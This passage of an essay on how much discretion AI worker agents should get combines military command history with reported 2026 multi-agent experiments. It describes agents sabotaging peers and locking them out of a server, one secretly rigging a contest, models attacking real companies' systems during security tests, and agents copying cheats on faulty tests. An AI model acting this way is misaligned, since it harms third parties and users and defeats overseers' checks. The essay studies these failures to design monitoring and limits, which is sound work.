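Historians disagree about what Tryon intended. Some think he may have miscalculated the space the ships needed. Others think he expected Markham to work out that Camperdown should pass outside Victoria. In that case, the disaster happened because a subordinate didn't realize how much discretion he had.

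In *The Rules of the Game* (1996), the historian Andrew Gordon connects the collision to the navy's disappointing performance at Jutland in 1916. Tryon had been training captains to follow the flagship's movements with few signals, and his death discredited the idea. The navy continued to rely on signals, and at Jutland some officers waited for orders that came late or not at all. But Jutland came 23 years after the collision, and poor signaling by the staff of the British battlecruisers also did harm there, so it is hard to say how much the loss of Tryon's system mattered.

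### The case for obedience

The Spectator drew the opposite lesson from the sinking and thought Tryon's memorandum might prove a greater misfortune than the collision. It argued that obeying an explicit order can be dangerous, but that there is "infinitely more danger in disobeying", because a subordinate can't know what the superior has in mind. If officers could reverse orders they didn't understand, no commander could carry out a strategy.

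Suppose 1% of an orchestrator's instructions are seriously wrong, and a worker that is free to ignore instructions rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 instructions, it avoids six mistakes but rejects about 50 sound instructions. Strict obedience is then better unless following a wrong instruction does more than eight times as much harm as rejecting a sound one.

If the worker objects and waits instead of acting on its own view, the orchestrator receives about 56 objections. As long as it judges them correctly, it avoids the same six mistakes and the worker still carries out every good instruction, but answering the objections takes time.

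Markham's delay in acknowledging the signal was an objection of this kind. When Tryon ordered the same maneuver in 1890, the officer in Markham's position withheld his acknowledgment until it was too late to make the turn. The court-martial regretted that Markham had not signaled his doubts, but thought it would be "fatal to the interests of the service" to blame him for obeying. The Admiralty later said that Markham was not justified in assuming Victoria would go around him, and that he should have acted much sooner.

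### Whether AI workers follow a flawed plan

Reid and colleagues believe AI agents are especially prone to carrying out a wrong plan exactly. They write that an agent typically accepts another agent's flawed output without question, whereas a human colleague might check a surprising figure. In their invented example, a forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and a purchasing agent then places rush orders for ten times as much material as needed. The purchasing agent could catch the mistake by comparing the forecast with last year's sales, but only if it has those figures and its instructions allow it to question the forecast.

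Reid and colleagues assert this tendency without measuring it, but the delegation experiments by Stojanovska, Shekkizhar and their colleagues support the claim. Workers followed briefs that misdescribed a book, and agents didn't check one another's claims without being prompted. Some agents did point out missing documents, but those are easier to notice than wrong figures.

The experiments did not compare tight and loose briefs for the same task, so they don't show that tight briefs make workers less likely to object. A designer can run that comparison in a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. One version of the refunds brief would contain a conversion list with a deliberate mistake, and the other would contain the same list plus the purpose of the job and an invitation to object. The designer would count how often workers given each version report the mistake before they change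 any code.

The idea of learned passivity is harder to apply to AI. Markham had a career to lose and had just received a rebuke that other ships could read, whereas an AI worker has no career and often no memory of earlier jobs. Fear of punishment also has no clear counterpart in a language model.

If human raters prefer answers that agree with them, training a model to earn high ratings will teach it to agree. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks without interruptions could teach it not to ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions, which suggests that training can also encourage asking.

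Passivity could also develop during a job. A long-running worker may stop making suggestions if its context shows that the orchestrator rejected the last four. A note from an earlier job that the orchestrator dislikes changes to the plan could have the same effect. A designer can test for this by giving the worker the same task with and without the record of past rejections. If the worker objects less often with the record, the orchestrator should remove old rejections from the worker's context or add the reasons for them.

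### Several commanders above one company

In Vietnam, radios and helicopters let senior American officers follow small units closely. Van Creveld's chapter "The Helicopter and the Computer" describes a company commander in a firefight on the ground while the battalion, brigade and division commanders circled above at different heights. Each could see part of the fight and ask for information or give advice, so the company commander had to deal with them as well as the enemy.

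Even one senior officer could override better local judgment. According to HistoryNet, Lieutenant Colonel Rutland Beard flew in on 21 May 1966, during Operation Crazy Horse, to meet Captain Don Warren, one of his company commanders. Within minutes they disagreed strongly about the plan. Flying in had not given Beard Warren's knowledge of the scene, but he insisted that Warren leave a 20-man mortar platoon behind at the landing zone. A much stronger enemy force then surrounded and destroyed the platoon. CherriesWriter's *This mortar platoon was surrounded outmanned and outgunned in Vietnam* (2022) argues that the losses would have been smaller if Beard had listened to Warren. That judgment benefits from hindsight, and the case involves one superior rather than several.

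An officer in a helicopter could also help an inexperienced company commander by seeing over the trees, directing artillery and bringing in reinforcements. Historians disagree about how much command from the air affected the war. Harry Summers blamed American strategy for neglecting North Vietnam, while Andrew Krepinevich blamed the army for fighting a conventional war against an insurgency. In both accounts, officers flying above a company are at most a small part of the explanation.

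The same problem can arise in a multi-agent system if the shop owner, the orchestrator and the refunds worker can all instruct the currency worker. Their messages may conflict, and answering them uses up context that the currency worker needs for its task. When this happens, the currency worker's log shows instructions from several senders and a growing share of turns spent on status reports. Designers can avoid this by letting only the refunds worker instruct the currency worker, while still letting anyone higher up read the log or stop the work.

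### If the orchestrator could see everything

AI may strengthen the case for central control by giving those in charge better information. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) reports that the US military's Maven system cut the time to turn satellite images into recommended targets from 12 hours to less than a minute. If headquarters can see the battlefield almost as quickly as the troops can, it needs to rely less on their judgment. An orchestrator is in an even better position, since it could read every worker's full log.

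Matei and Reed want AI to support mission command, but they warn that greater visibility can tempt senior commanders "to hover over every tactical decision". They cite research by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis, who found that additional information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. Matei and Reed recommend sending plentiful data up the chain of command, where AI organizes and condenses it, and sending only short, relevant guidance down. They support this mainly with doctrine and descriptions of existing systems, and they don't test whether commanders who work this way make better decisions.

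The same reply applies to an orchestrator that reads every log. Forty workers with 50,000-token logs produce two million tokens, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that an orchestrator becomes less sure of its next step as reports accumulate. A job small enough for the orchestrator to absorb every log may not need workers. It is better to keep the logs outside the orchestrator's context and let it look up particular facts, such as how the refunds worker handled rounding.

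Detailed command is still a good choice for some work. Workers have little local knowledge to add when the orchestrator has read every call to the old payment library, each call has one correct replacement, and the code won't change during the job. A conversion list will then save time and keep their work consistent. Before sending the list to every worker, the orchestrator can have one apply it to a single file and report every line that didn't fit.

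## What goes wrong when workers have too much discretion

An orchestrator could replace the conversion list with a bare goal, such as "make refunds work through the new vendor". The refunds worker would no longer have to wait for answers or carry out steps it knows are wrong. But it would also decide which shared resources to use, which nearby problems to fix and what counts as success, and those choices can damage work it never sees.

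| Failure | What happens in the payment job | Signs in the run logs |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Local success at the whole's expense | The refunds worker finishes early by using up the day's quota of trial charges on the vendor's test system | One worker's tests pass while the others' calls to the same service fail |
| Collisions between workers | The checkout and refunds workers keep rewriting a shared file to suit their own parts | The same lines change back and forth; each worker describes the other's edits as errors |
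| Drift from the purpose | The refunds worker lacks a password and spends hours trying to get one | Actions on accounts or websites that the brief doesn't name |
| Copied misconduct | The subscriptions worker sees that a colleague passed a faulty test by writing in the expected answer, and does the same | A forbidden shortcut appears soon after a worker opens another's code |
| Identical mistakes | All the workers retry a failed call at the same moment and overload the test system | Nearly identical choices at nearly the same time, even without any contact |

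A worker's own log can look normal during most of these failures. The refunds worker's log, for example, would show only that its trial charges went through. The orchestrator has to compare several logs from the same period to find the problem.

### Steinmetz takes the wrong road

In August 1870, at the start of the Franco-Prussian War, Moltke planned to trap a French force just inside the border. The Second Army would hold it in place while the First Army, under General Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz, struck its flank and rear. Steinmetz instead moved straight toward the French at Spicheren. He used roads Moltke had reserved for the Second Army and separated that army's leading units from its main body.

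One of Steinmetz's division commanders attacked the heights at Spicheren on 6 August, and nearby units marched toward the sound of the guns. The Prussians won, but they had about twice as many men killed or wounded as the French, and Moltke lost his chance to surround the enemy there. For the next few days, he assigned roads to the armies by royal command. On 18 August, Steinmetz attacked head-on at Gravelotte before the flanking attack that decided the battle had begun, and his troops suffered terrible losses. According to Larousse's *Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz*, Moltke removed him from command for insubordination outside Metz.

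Steinmetz seems to have cared about his own army's share of the fighting. Another biography, also called *Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz*, reports that he took an order to clear the roads for a prince's Second Army as an attempt to crowd "a humbler comrade" out of the battle. He hid the location of his headquarters to protect his independence.

Some historians put part of the blame on Moltke. In his telegram of 3 August, he told Steinmetz where to assemble and that both armies would fight together, but he didn't explain that the plan depended on the First Army arriving from the side. His mid-August orders were also ambiguous. Steinmetz had also spent his career in an army that honored boldness even when it failed. In its official history, the general staff praised a corps commander for attacking the Danes at Missunde in 1864, although the attack failed with nearly 200 casualties.

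### Kluck's First Army before the Marne

The German invasion of France in 1914 is a larger example of local success. RealClearHistory's *Analyzing First Battle of Marne* (2019) notes that German forces won almost every engagement but lost the campaign. It concludes that an army can believe in mission command but practice it badly enough to do harm.

Moltke's nephew, also called Helmuth von Moltke, was now chief of the general staff. General Alexander von Kluck's First Army was on the far right of the advance, and General Karl von Bülow's Second Army was next to it. On the night of 2 September, Moltke radioed that he intended to drive the French southeast, away from Paris. The First Army was to follow the Second and protect the flank of the whole advance.

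Kluck was already about a day's march ahead of Bülow, so falling in behind him would have meant stopping for two days. According to *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 2*, Kluck and his chief of staff took advantage of the order's ambiguity. They left one fairly weak corps to guard against an attack from Paris and pursued the French with the rest. Moltke found out on 4 September, when Kluck sent him the orders he had given his army. A senior staff officer called this disobedience and urged Moltke to consider dismissing Kluck. Moltke refused, citing the principle of mission command.

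Moltke decided to make his next order so clear that Kluck would have to follow it. The order turned both armies to face Paris, a complete change of plan. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 3* argues that Moltke should have explained it to his army commanders in person, since they still believed they were close to victory. Instead, he stayed in Luxembourg and sent a lieutenant colonel, who saw Kluck's chief of staff but not Kluck.

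By then the French had attacked the weak corps on the flank. Kluck turned to meet them and eventually pulled two more corps away from Bülow's side. This opened a gap of about 50 kilometers between the two armies. British and French troops advanced into it, and on 9 September the German armies began to retreat.

In his memoirs, *Alexander von Kluck on the First Battle of the Marne, September 1914*, von Kluck (1920) argues that he could not carry out the order of 2 September because only his army was far enough forward to drive the French away from Paris. He also complains that headquarters told him too little. He thought all the German armies were winning until the evening of 5 September, when he learned that those on the left had stalled and that the French could move troops from there to Paris. He was writing after a defeat that many people blamed on him, but he quotes a message from 4 September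 in which he asked for reinforcements and for news of the other armies.

Historians offer Kluck some support. History of War's *Alexander von Kluck, German General, 1846-1934* argues that the gap he allowed to open doomed the German plan, not his turn to the east of Paris. The Germans had successfully tried a similar move in a 1905 staff exercise, so the turn was not a reckless invention. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik* considers Kluck one of the best German army commanders of 1914 and faults Moltke for losing control of such an aggressive general.

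From his position, Kluck could pursue the French or protect the flank, but not both, and Moltke's order did not make clear which mattered more. Lee's order to Ewell had the same fault. Kluck's delay in reporting is harder to excuse. The German infantry regulations of 1906 required officers to depart from an order that events had overtaken, but also to tell their superior they had done so. If Kluck had reported on 2 September, Moltke would have had two more days to insist on the flank guard or send help.

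Steinmetz and Kluck behaved like many other senior German commanders. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an article in an Australian Army journal, summarizes a study by the historian Marco Sigg of German command from the 1860s to 1945. Sigg found that senior commanders consistently used their freedom to go well beyond their orders, but he found less evidence of mission command at lower levels. The German army also treated passivity as a worse mistake than a wrong action. A company that trains a model mainly to finish its tasks, with little reward for stopping when it should, may give the model a similar preference for action.

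### Three agents and one server

Unlike Kluck and Bülow, the three agents in an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 had no common superior. Their orders were incompatible, because each had to rewrite the same program, on the same server, in a different programming language. All three ran on the same model, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment after seeing similar behavior in real use. It ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

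The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work. Whichever model they ran on, they quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. Some disguised what they were doing. In many runs, one agent ended the contest by locking the others out of the server.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended: force, passivity (all but one agent gave up), truce, and no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

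The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some of its episodes, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action faster.

Some of the truces are also worrying. In many successful episodes, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, which is what their users would probably have wanted. But in several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which programming language made the program run best. One agent privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor its own language. The losers then conceded and abandoned their users' instructions, though the decision belonged to the three users, none of whom had agreed to a contest.

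An agent in this position can't do everything its user asked, so it should stop and report the conflict. An orchestrator that reads only final reports could easily miss that workers agreed to drop part of their instructions, because "we agreed on one language" sounds like good teamwork. It should respond to that phrase by asking what each worker's instructions were and who approved the change.

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that well-behaved agents can still behave badly as a group. Anthropic's experiment partly supports this, because each agent began with an ordinary, legitimate task. But the agents also committed sabotage, so the conflict exposed faults in the individual models too.

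### When every worker has the same idea

Identical agents can get in one another's way even when their goals are compatible. In one Anthropic trial, 18 of 30 game-building agents chose the same name for their lines of work. Those 18 had all started at the same time on the same model. In another trial, agents wrote short stories with no guidance on what to write about, and several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

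Duplicate names are a nuisance that software can detect at once, but agents' habit of making the same choice did far more damage when they had to share a scarce resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so each tried to get its own jobs through by repeating its requests about 30 times a second. Asking more often makes sense for one agent if the others don't, but they all did it. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

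Shared habits also change the risk, even if the average number of mistakes stays the same. Suppose each of 40 workers has a 2% chance of deciding to delete a shared folder of old test data. An average of 0.8 workers per job will decide to delete it, whether or not they decide independently. If they do decide independently, it is practically impossible for all 40 to make the mistake on the same job. But all 40 will make it in one job out of fifty if they always decide alike, and no worker will be left to object. Real workers fall somewhere between these extremes. Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more than those in its trials, because they will have different information and often different models.

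For the same reason, agreement between workers is weaker evidence than it looks. If three workers on the same model all decide that rounding down is correct, the orchestrator may learn little more than it would from one.

### Reckless pursuit of a task

Agents can also do serious harm on their own. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Each model had to find secret information on a fictional company's computer. It was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic's earlier report on three of the incidents describes the task as open-ended, with no prescribed method. The instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

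Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the exercise's fictional target and the model could reach it.

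Anthropic blames two faults in the models. One is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The other is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions.

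The model seems to have continued partly because of what it had already done. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident from points close to harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Position of the reminder | Share of replays in which the model stopped |
| :- | :- |
| Immediately before the model's next step | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
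| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

These replays suggest that once a worker is pursuing a bad plan, a reminder works best right before the next risky action. Software could insert one whenever a worker asks to use an account or website that its brief doesn't name. Because the model was already pursuing a bad plan in these replays, the figures don't show how quickly a limit given at the start loses its effect.

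Each incident involved a single agent, with no sign that it tried to coordinate with others, hide its actions or pursue a goal beyond its task. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A rate of 30% is still too high for a designer to rely on the model alone.

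An orchestrator can make the same mistake as the people who wrote those instructions. It might tell the refunds worker that it is connected to the vendor's test system when it is connected to the live one. A worker that accepts this without question may dismiss a real customer's name as realistic test data. The brief should instead tell the worker to check the connection and stop if anything looks real.

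### How cheating spreads

Workers that can read one another's work may also pick up bad methods from it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem, but it could make the faulty test pass only by cheating.

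Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, in which software labeled each submission accepted or rejected. In the first round, when this record was empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid found that the main cause was a sentence telling teams that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and were not given the sentence. An orchestrator that defines success as "the existing refund tests pass" gives its worker much the same message.

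When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents that cheated wrote their own code instead of copying the teammate's, so a search for duplicated lines would not have found them. In their written reasoning, they often gave the earlier acceptance as a justification.

Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labeled it rejected. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows how to pass a test that no correct solution can pass.

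Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the record labeled the cheat accepted. After a teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was already labeled accepted. In a test with one cheater and no labels, a second warning reduced the number of cheats from 12 to 2 out of 80. A note placed in the record, above the honest agent's code, made almost no difference.

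Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record did not label any submission as accepted. On the first of two problems, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it was 12% after three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

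The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also depends on the model. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna. Every other OpenAI model Vaid tested was also more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times. Cheating carried over to a new problem mainly within one conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new worker for each task may therefore limit how much cheating carries over.

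Similar cheating has occurred outside such controlled experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is not yet clear how strongly cheating spread between agents in recent incidents. In one case, agents probably found the message board where others shared cheats only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. This objection doesn't apply to most of Vaid's experiments, because Vaid chose what each agent saw.

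### Which failures needed limits and which needed a better brief

A limit could easily have prevented some of these failures, but others came from what the agents or generals had been told.

| Failure | Effect of a tighter limit | Effect of a better brief |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Steinmetz blocks the Second Army | Fixed roads would have kept the armies apart if he had obeyed | Knowing his part in the plan would have given him a reason to wait |
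| Kluck exposes the flank | Little, since he stretched the limits he already had | A clear priority and news of the other armies might have changed his decision |
| Three agents fight over a server | Without control over one another's access, no agent could lock the rest out | One agreed language would have removed the conflict |
| Agents flood the job queue | A cap on requests would have prevented it | Assigned times would have worked if the agents had kept to them |
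| Models attack real companies | Cutting off the internet would have prevented it | A list of permitted targets would probably have helped Opus 4.7 more than Mythos 5 |
| Agents copy a cheat | Hidden tests would have kept the cheat from earning acceptance | Admitting that the test was faulty reduced copying but didn't end it |

Limits work best when software can enforce them and the worker has no good reason to cross them. If 40 workers each send 30 requests a second to a test system that can answer only ten a second, fewer than one request in a hundred gets an answer. If software limits each worker to one request every five seconds, the total falls to eight a second, and the system can answer them all. Under this limit, a worker writing code for refunds can still choose how to design it.

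Anthropic believes that the security incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been isolated from the internet as intended. A better brief would have been less reliable than isolation. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the evidence only suggested that its surroundings were real, and it gave up its original route only after a message stated this outright.

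The brief already set a limit on cheating, but many agents ignored it. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid has not tested this. Disclosing the test's fault in a note cut copying from 86% to 44% with GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% with GPT-5.6-luna.

Limiting workers' discretion doesn't fix problems with their orders, as the cases of Kluck and the three agents on the server show. Moltke tried to control Kluck with a stricter order, but it arrived too late and without the explanation Kluck needed to make sense of it. If Anthropic had prevented its three agents from interfering with one another, they would have stopped fighting, but at most one could have carried out its order. Someone with authority over all three had to choose the language. In the payment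 job, the orchestrator would make that kind of choice, or the shop owner would if the owner's own instructions conflicted.

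## Checking the work and changing the amount of discretion

When an orchestrator sets limits for a new worker, it is mostly guessing how good the worker's decisions will be. Once the work begins, the orchestrator can record those decisions, check some of them and adjust the limits based on what it finds.

### Starting narrow and widening by class

A worker can be reliable at one kind of decision and poor at another. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites published tests in which Claude Mythos Preview solved a robotics task rated at 30 hours on all six tries, but failed both tries at a task rated at ten seconds that a model from three years earlier had solved. Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, therefore wants commanders to certify agents for particular tasks. An orchestrator can do the same by keeping a separate record for each class of decision.

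| Class of decision | Rule at the start | How to check it | Rule after a good record |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Structure of the refund code | Act and report | Run tests the worker can't see | Act freely |
| New failure codes in the shared payments document | Approval first | Compare each entry with the vendor's documents | Act and report |
| Rebuilding the shared test database | Approval first | Compare the data before and after | Veto window |
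| Whether new refund terms comply with consumer law | Approval first | Have a lawyer read the advice | Approval first |

Software should log each decision's class, the options the worker rejected, and the versions of the model and the brief. Nichols would also have military units record every human intervention. If interventions aren't logged, a worker could end up with a perfect record even though someone keeps correcting its mistakes midway.

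The orchestrator then checks a random sample from each class. It should not use the worker's report to choose the sample, because the worker won't mention a mistake it hasn't noticed. If a human checks the work, the sample should be small, since people tend to stop reading a long run of requests. When a class has a good enough record, the orchestrator loosens the rule for that class alone. It tightens the rule again after a serious failure or a change of model.

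An agent can be given more freedom sooner for some classes of work than for others. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that agents do well at software partly because programs can test the output and errors show up quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person to check it, and a long-range plan has no correct answer to compare it with. The refunds worker's legal advice therefore still needs approval first, however good it sounds. Reid and colleagues also distinguish succeeding once from succeeding consistently, and note that rewording a prompt slightly can change a model's results. A good check therefore repeats the same task with the brief worded differently.

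### What a checker is worth

Suppose a job has ten parts, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and the job fails if any part is wrong. If a checker catches a share *c* of the errors and the worker fixes those correctly, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ,

where *p* is the chance that a part is wrong and *n* is the number of parts.

| Checking | Errors left in each part | Chance that the job fails |
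| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 5% | 40% |
| One checker that catches 30% of errors | 3.5% | 30% |
| One checker that catches 80% of errors | 1% | 10% |
| Two independent checkers that each catch 80% | 0.2% | 2% |

If a failed job costs the shop $500, the better single checker saves about $153 per job, so it is worth up to $15 a part. The weaker one is worth about $5 a part.

A checker might catch only 30% of errors because it makes the same mistakes as the workers. If the refunds worker misreads the vendor's rule on partial refunds, a reviewer running on the same model may misread it too. Starting the reviewer with a fresh context removes assumptions the worker picked up, but not those that come from the model's training. A reviewer on a different model, or a test that compares the code's output with the vendor's own worked examples, has a better chance of finding the error.

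The calculation assumes that an error in one part doesn't make an error in another more likely, and that a checker is equally likely to catch any error. If the ten parts always went wrong together, the job would fail only 5% of the time, but every part would need repair. The figure for two checkers is especially sensitive to these assumptions. If the second catches only 30% of what the first missed, the failure rate is 7% instead of 2%, and if both miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, allows for this kind of correlation when proving how far a second approval can reduce errors. A designer can measure the overlap by planting known mistakes in finished work and recording which ones each checker finds.

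Checking only a sample protects the job less. If the better checker reads only five of the ten parts, the chance of failure is still 26%. An orchestrator should check every part that could make the whole job fail, and use samples to judge how much discretion the worker has earned.

### How long a good record has to be

A worker that is wrong 5% of the time has slightly less than a one in twenty chance of making 59 decisions without a mistake, so an orchestrator that sees 59 correct decisions can be fairly confident that the worker's error rate is below 5%. If the checker misses some errors, the worker looks better than it is, and the orchestrator needs to see more decisions without a detected mistake to be as confident.

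| Error rate to rule out | Clean decisions needed with a perfect checker | With a checker that catches 80% | With a checker that catches 30% |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 9,985 |

A single payment job may include only a dozen decisions about the structure of the code, so the record has to build up over many similar jobs or come from tests in a copy of the system.

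A worker with an error rate of 1% has an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 decisions, so an orchestrator that went back to the starting rules after every mistake would rarely give even a good worker much freedom. For minor mistakes, the orchestrator should compare the worker's error rate with the rate it had decided to accept. After a serious or irreversible mistake, it should tighten the limits at once, at least until it knows the cause. If the brief was wrong, the orchestrator should correct it. If the worker cheated to pass a test, the orchestrator should tighten the limits on the other classes too, because the same habit could affect them.

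A change of model is more dangerous because nothing may look wrong at first. Suppose a new version raises the error rate from 1% to 10%, and the orchestrator checks one decision in ten with a checker that catches 80% of errors. On average, it will find the first mistake after 125 decisions, by which time the worker has made about a dozen. If it checks every decision, it will find the first after about 13, when the worker has usually made only one or two. The orchestrator should therefore return to the starting rules after a change of model and check every decision until the new model has its own record. Nichols likewise wants technical officers to revalidate any model that a commander retrains.

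### The directed telescope

A commander who relies on subordinates' reports learns only what they choose to include. The historian Martin van Creveld uses the term "directed telescope" for a commander's own way of getting information outside those reports, usually by sending a few trusted officers to see for themselves. *The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985), a study for the US Army, traces the practice back to Alexander the Great.

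Napoleon found that routine reports lacked detail and that his commanders were often biased about morale and leadership in their own units, so he sent aides to check what they told him. He ordered one aide, Lebrun, to visit a corps and describe its infantry, artillery, supplies and hospitals, along with any rumors.

In the Second World War, the British field marshal Bernard Montgomery sent six to eight young liaison officers, mostly majors with combat experience, to the front to ask for exact positions, ammunition levels, casualties and the next day's plan. He then questioned them closely, and the questioning was sometimes grueling. Winston Churchill watched a session that lasted nearly two hours and thought it gave Montgomery an invaluable cross-check on the reports from his various headquarters.

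An orchestrator can use a separate worker as a directed telescope by giving it read-only access to the other workers' full logs. If the refunds worker reports only that refunds now work, the orchestrator can ask this observer how the code handles half a cent. The observer returns a short answer and the log lines that support it, so the orchestrator doesn't have to read the rest.

The U.S. Marine Corps quotes van Creveld's observation that an organization with too little information for a task can either increase its capacity to process information or redesign the task to need less. A telescope increases that capacity, and giving workers more discretion reduces the information needed. The Marine Corps also warns that some information leads to overcontrol.

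Observers sent to check work can end up interfering with it. Griffin describes some who had too much authority and gave orders in their commander's name to officers who outranked them. Other commanders believed their observers without question and made decisions that led to defeat. Griffin considers these abuses exceptions, but chose cases based on the sources available at one army college, so the study can't show how common they were.

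Better communications made it easier for commanders to check on subordinates and intervene. According to StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2016), by the 1960s the White House could telephone a battalion commander in the Vietnamese bush. Abel, in *Controlling C3*, argues that an officer acts less boldly when a superior 6,000 miles away can countermand the decision. An AI worker that starts fresh doesn't have this worry, but interference can still spoil its work. An orchestrator that checks halfway through may see a failed attempt and send a correction for something the worker was about to fix.

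An observer should be able to read workers' logs but not instruct them. The orchestrator should step in only if a worker is about to do something irreversible, break a limit or contradict a decision that other workers rely on. It should also check the log lines the observer cites, much as Montgomery questioned his majors, because the observer can be wrong.

### One lying scout and one decisive fact

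Anthropic's August 2026 study tested how well agents judge the reports they receive. In each episode, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scouts, whose reports Anthropic had scripted, each described part of that world. One of them lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' areas overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

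As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy held at around 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic compared the listeners with a simple rule that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. An orchestrator's software could use a similar rule to flag a worker whose reports repeatedly conflict with other workers' reports.

The rule works only if reports overlap, and in many systems they don't. If only the refunds worker has read the refund code, no other report can contradict a false one about it. The orchestrator can create some overlap by asking both the refunds worker and the checkout worker how the new library rounds. Even then, two workers on the same model may misread the library in the same way and outvote a third that is right. This problem did not arise with Anthropic's scouts, because only one of them was unreliable.

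The study's other experiment on trust showed the danger of believing the majority. Except when the agents were Mythos 5, groups of four usually voted for the wrong option because the facts they all had favored it, while the facts for the right option were split among them. Anthropic compares this with research on human groups, whose members often don't mention what only they know, or don't press it once a consensus has formed.

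An orchestrator that was more suspicious of every worker would be harder for a lying scout to fool, but it would also be quicker to dismiss the one worker with the decisive fact. People handle this by making trust depend on circumstances. Courts, for instance, discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Anthropic notes that agents have no comparable institutions and no reputation to lose.

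An orchestrator can still apply the principle. It should first ask each worker what it found that the others may not have seen, and then ask what it recommends. When one worker disagrees with the rest, the orchestrator should examine that worker's evidence instead of counting votes. If only the currency worker reports that the vendor rejects refunds in yen, one trial refund on the test system will show whether the report is correct.

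### How far military trust carries over

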